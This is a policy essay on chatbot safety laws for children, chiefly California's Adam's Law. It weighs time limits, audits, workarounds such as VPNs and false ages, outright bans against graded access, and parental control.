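Nobody can yet measure the effects of California's time limits or the federal proposals, because none is in force. The 2025 law will provide some data, since companies must report from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. But a rise in referrals could mean either that more users are in crisis or that companies are better at noticing them.

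Adam's Law also requires independent audits, with the first due by January 2029. Auditors must describe how companies tested whether their protections work, but the public will see only a summary. Companies could learn more by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then following up on what users did with the advice.

Users can get around the limits in several ways. A child can give a false age or borrow an adult's account. The two-hour limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child can spend two hours on one company's chatbots and then switch to another's. Virtual private networks can make a child in California appear to be elsewhere. Their use rose sharply in the United Kingdom when age checks for pornography began in July 2025. People who want no limits can run a downloadable model on their own computer.

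If users move to less careful services, a restriction could increase harm among the people it was meant to protect. Adam's Law covers small companies too, but exempts those with under $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. A teenager who leaves a large provider for a small one may therefore end up using a chatbot that no independent auditor has checked.

Companies can also shape the rules. The framework behind Adam's Law began as a ballot measure proposed by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to a California State Assembly analysis. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products from state rules. Children who use an exempt product for the same purpose as a regulated one can be just as exposed.

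People without a good alternative lose the most when a restriction works. In the British survey for Uswitch, people who would take a chatbot's advice over a professional's gave speed (43%) and cost (41%) as reasons. A fifth of those surveyed said they would feel embarrassed or judged if they asked a professional. Among chatbot users, 21% said they now open up more to friends and family, and 16% said they open up less. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the chatbot caused the change. But the survey answers suggest that some excluded users would get no advice rather than better advice.

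Restrictions can also block uses that don't worry lawmakers. Civil liberties groups told The Record that the GUARD Act's broad wording could keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a similar case against blanket bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Supporters of a ban can answer that children managed without chatbots until recently, and that schools could still provide supervised tools. That answer is stronger for companionship than for schoolwork, where it depends on the school having such a tool.

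### Bans and graded access

In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred anyone under 18 from using chatbots unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Adam's Law instead lets children use chatbots under limits. This is a form of graded access, in which riskier uses require more safeguards.

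Suppose a 15-year-old with a cold asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, and both contain paracetamol. Under a ban that covered this chatbot, she would get no answer, whether dangerous or useful. An earlier version of Adam's Law would also have kept the chatbot from giving her health advice, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law forbids only diagnosis and treatment, so the chatbot could probably tell her that both medicines contain the same ingredient. It is less clear whether telling her how much to take would count as treatment, and a cautious company might refuse to answer at all.

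A ban protects children even from dangers that nobody has foreseen. Graded access keeps the benefits, but only if the safeguards work, and many of the safeguards in Adam's Law are untested against bad advice. The law may also lead companies to ban children, though it doesn't require them to. A company that keeps children out must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids most of the other duties, including the audits. Companies that earn little from young users may find this cheaper than building the protections. Lecher reports that OpenAI, which supports the law, expects it to allow "continued access to useful AI tools".

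People also disagree about parental control. Under Adam's Law, a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account cannot change the two-hour limit, however sensibly they use the chatbot. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that a federal proposal would impose a single approach on all families. The Californian rule gives parents more choice, because they can adjust each default, but it helps only families where a parent takes part.

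For adults, companies could restrict access according to how much harm a mistake could do. A chatbot might answer trivia freely, show the relevant lines of the package leaflet beside answers about medicines, and ask for the user's own judgment before giving its view on a large investment. For a decision that could kill someone, it might give general information but leave the recommendation to a professional. Lange's account of fiduciary duty supports varying restrictions by product in a similar way, since a company would owe more to users of a companion designed for intimate conversations than to users of a productivity tool.

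Such a system would have to recognise risky questions, and it would sometimes fail. A user could describe a real overdose as part of a story, or pretend to be asking for a friend. Someone with a harmless question might face an unnecessary delay. These mistakes would usually do less harm than wrongly barring someone from the whole service, because a user who met an unnecessary safeguard on one question could still get help with the next.
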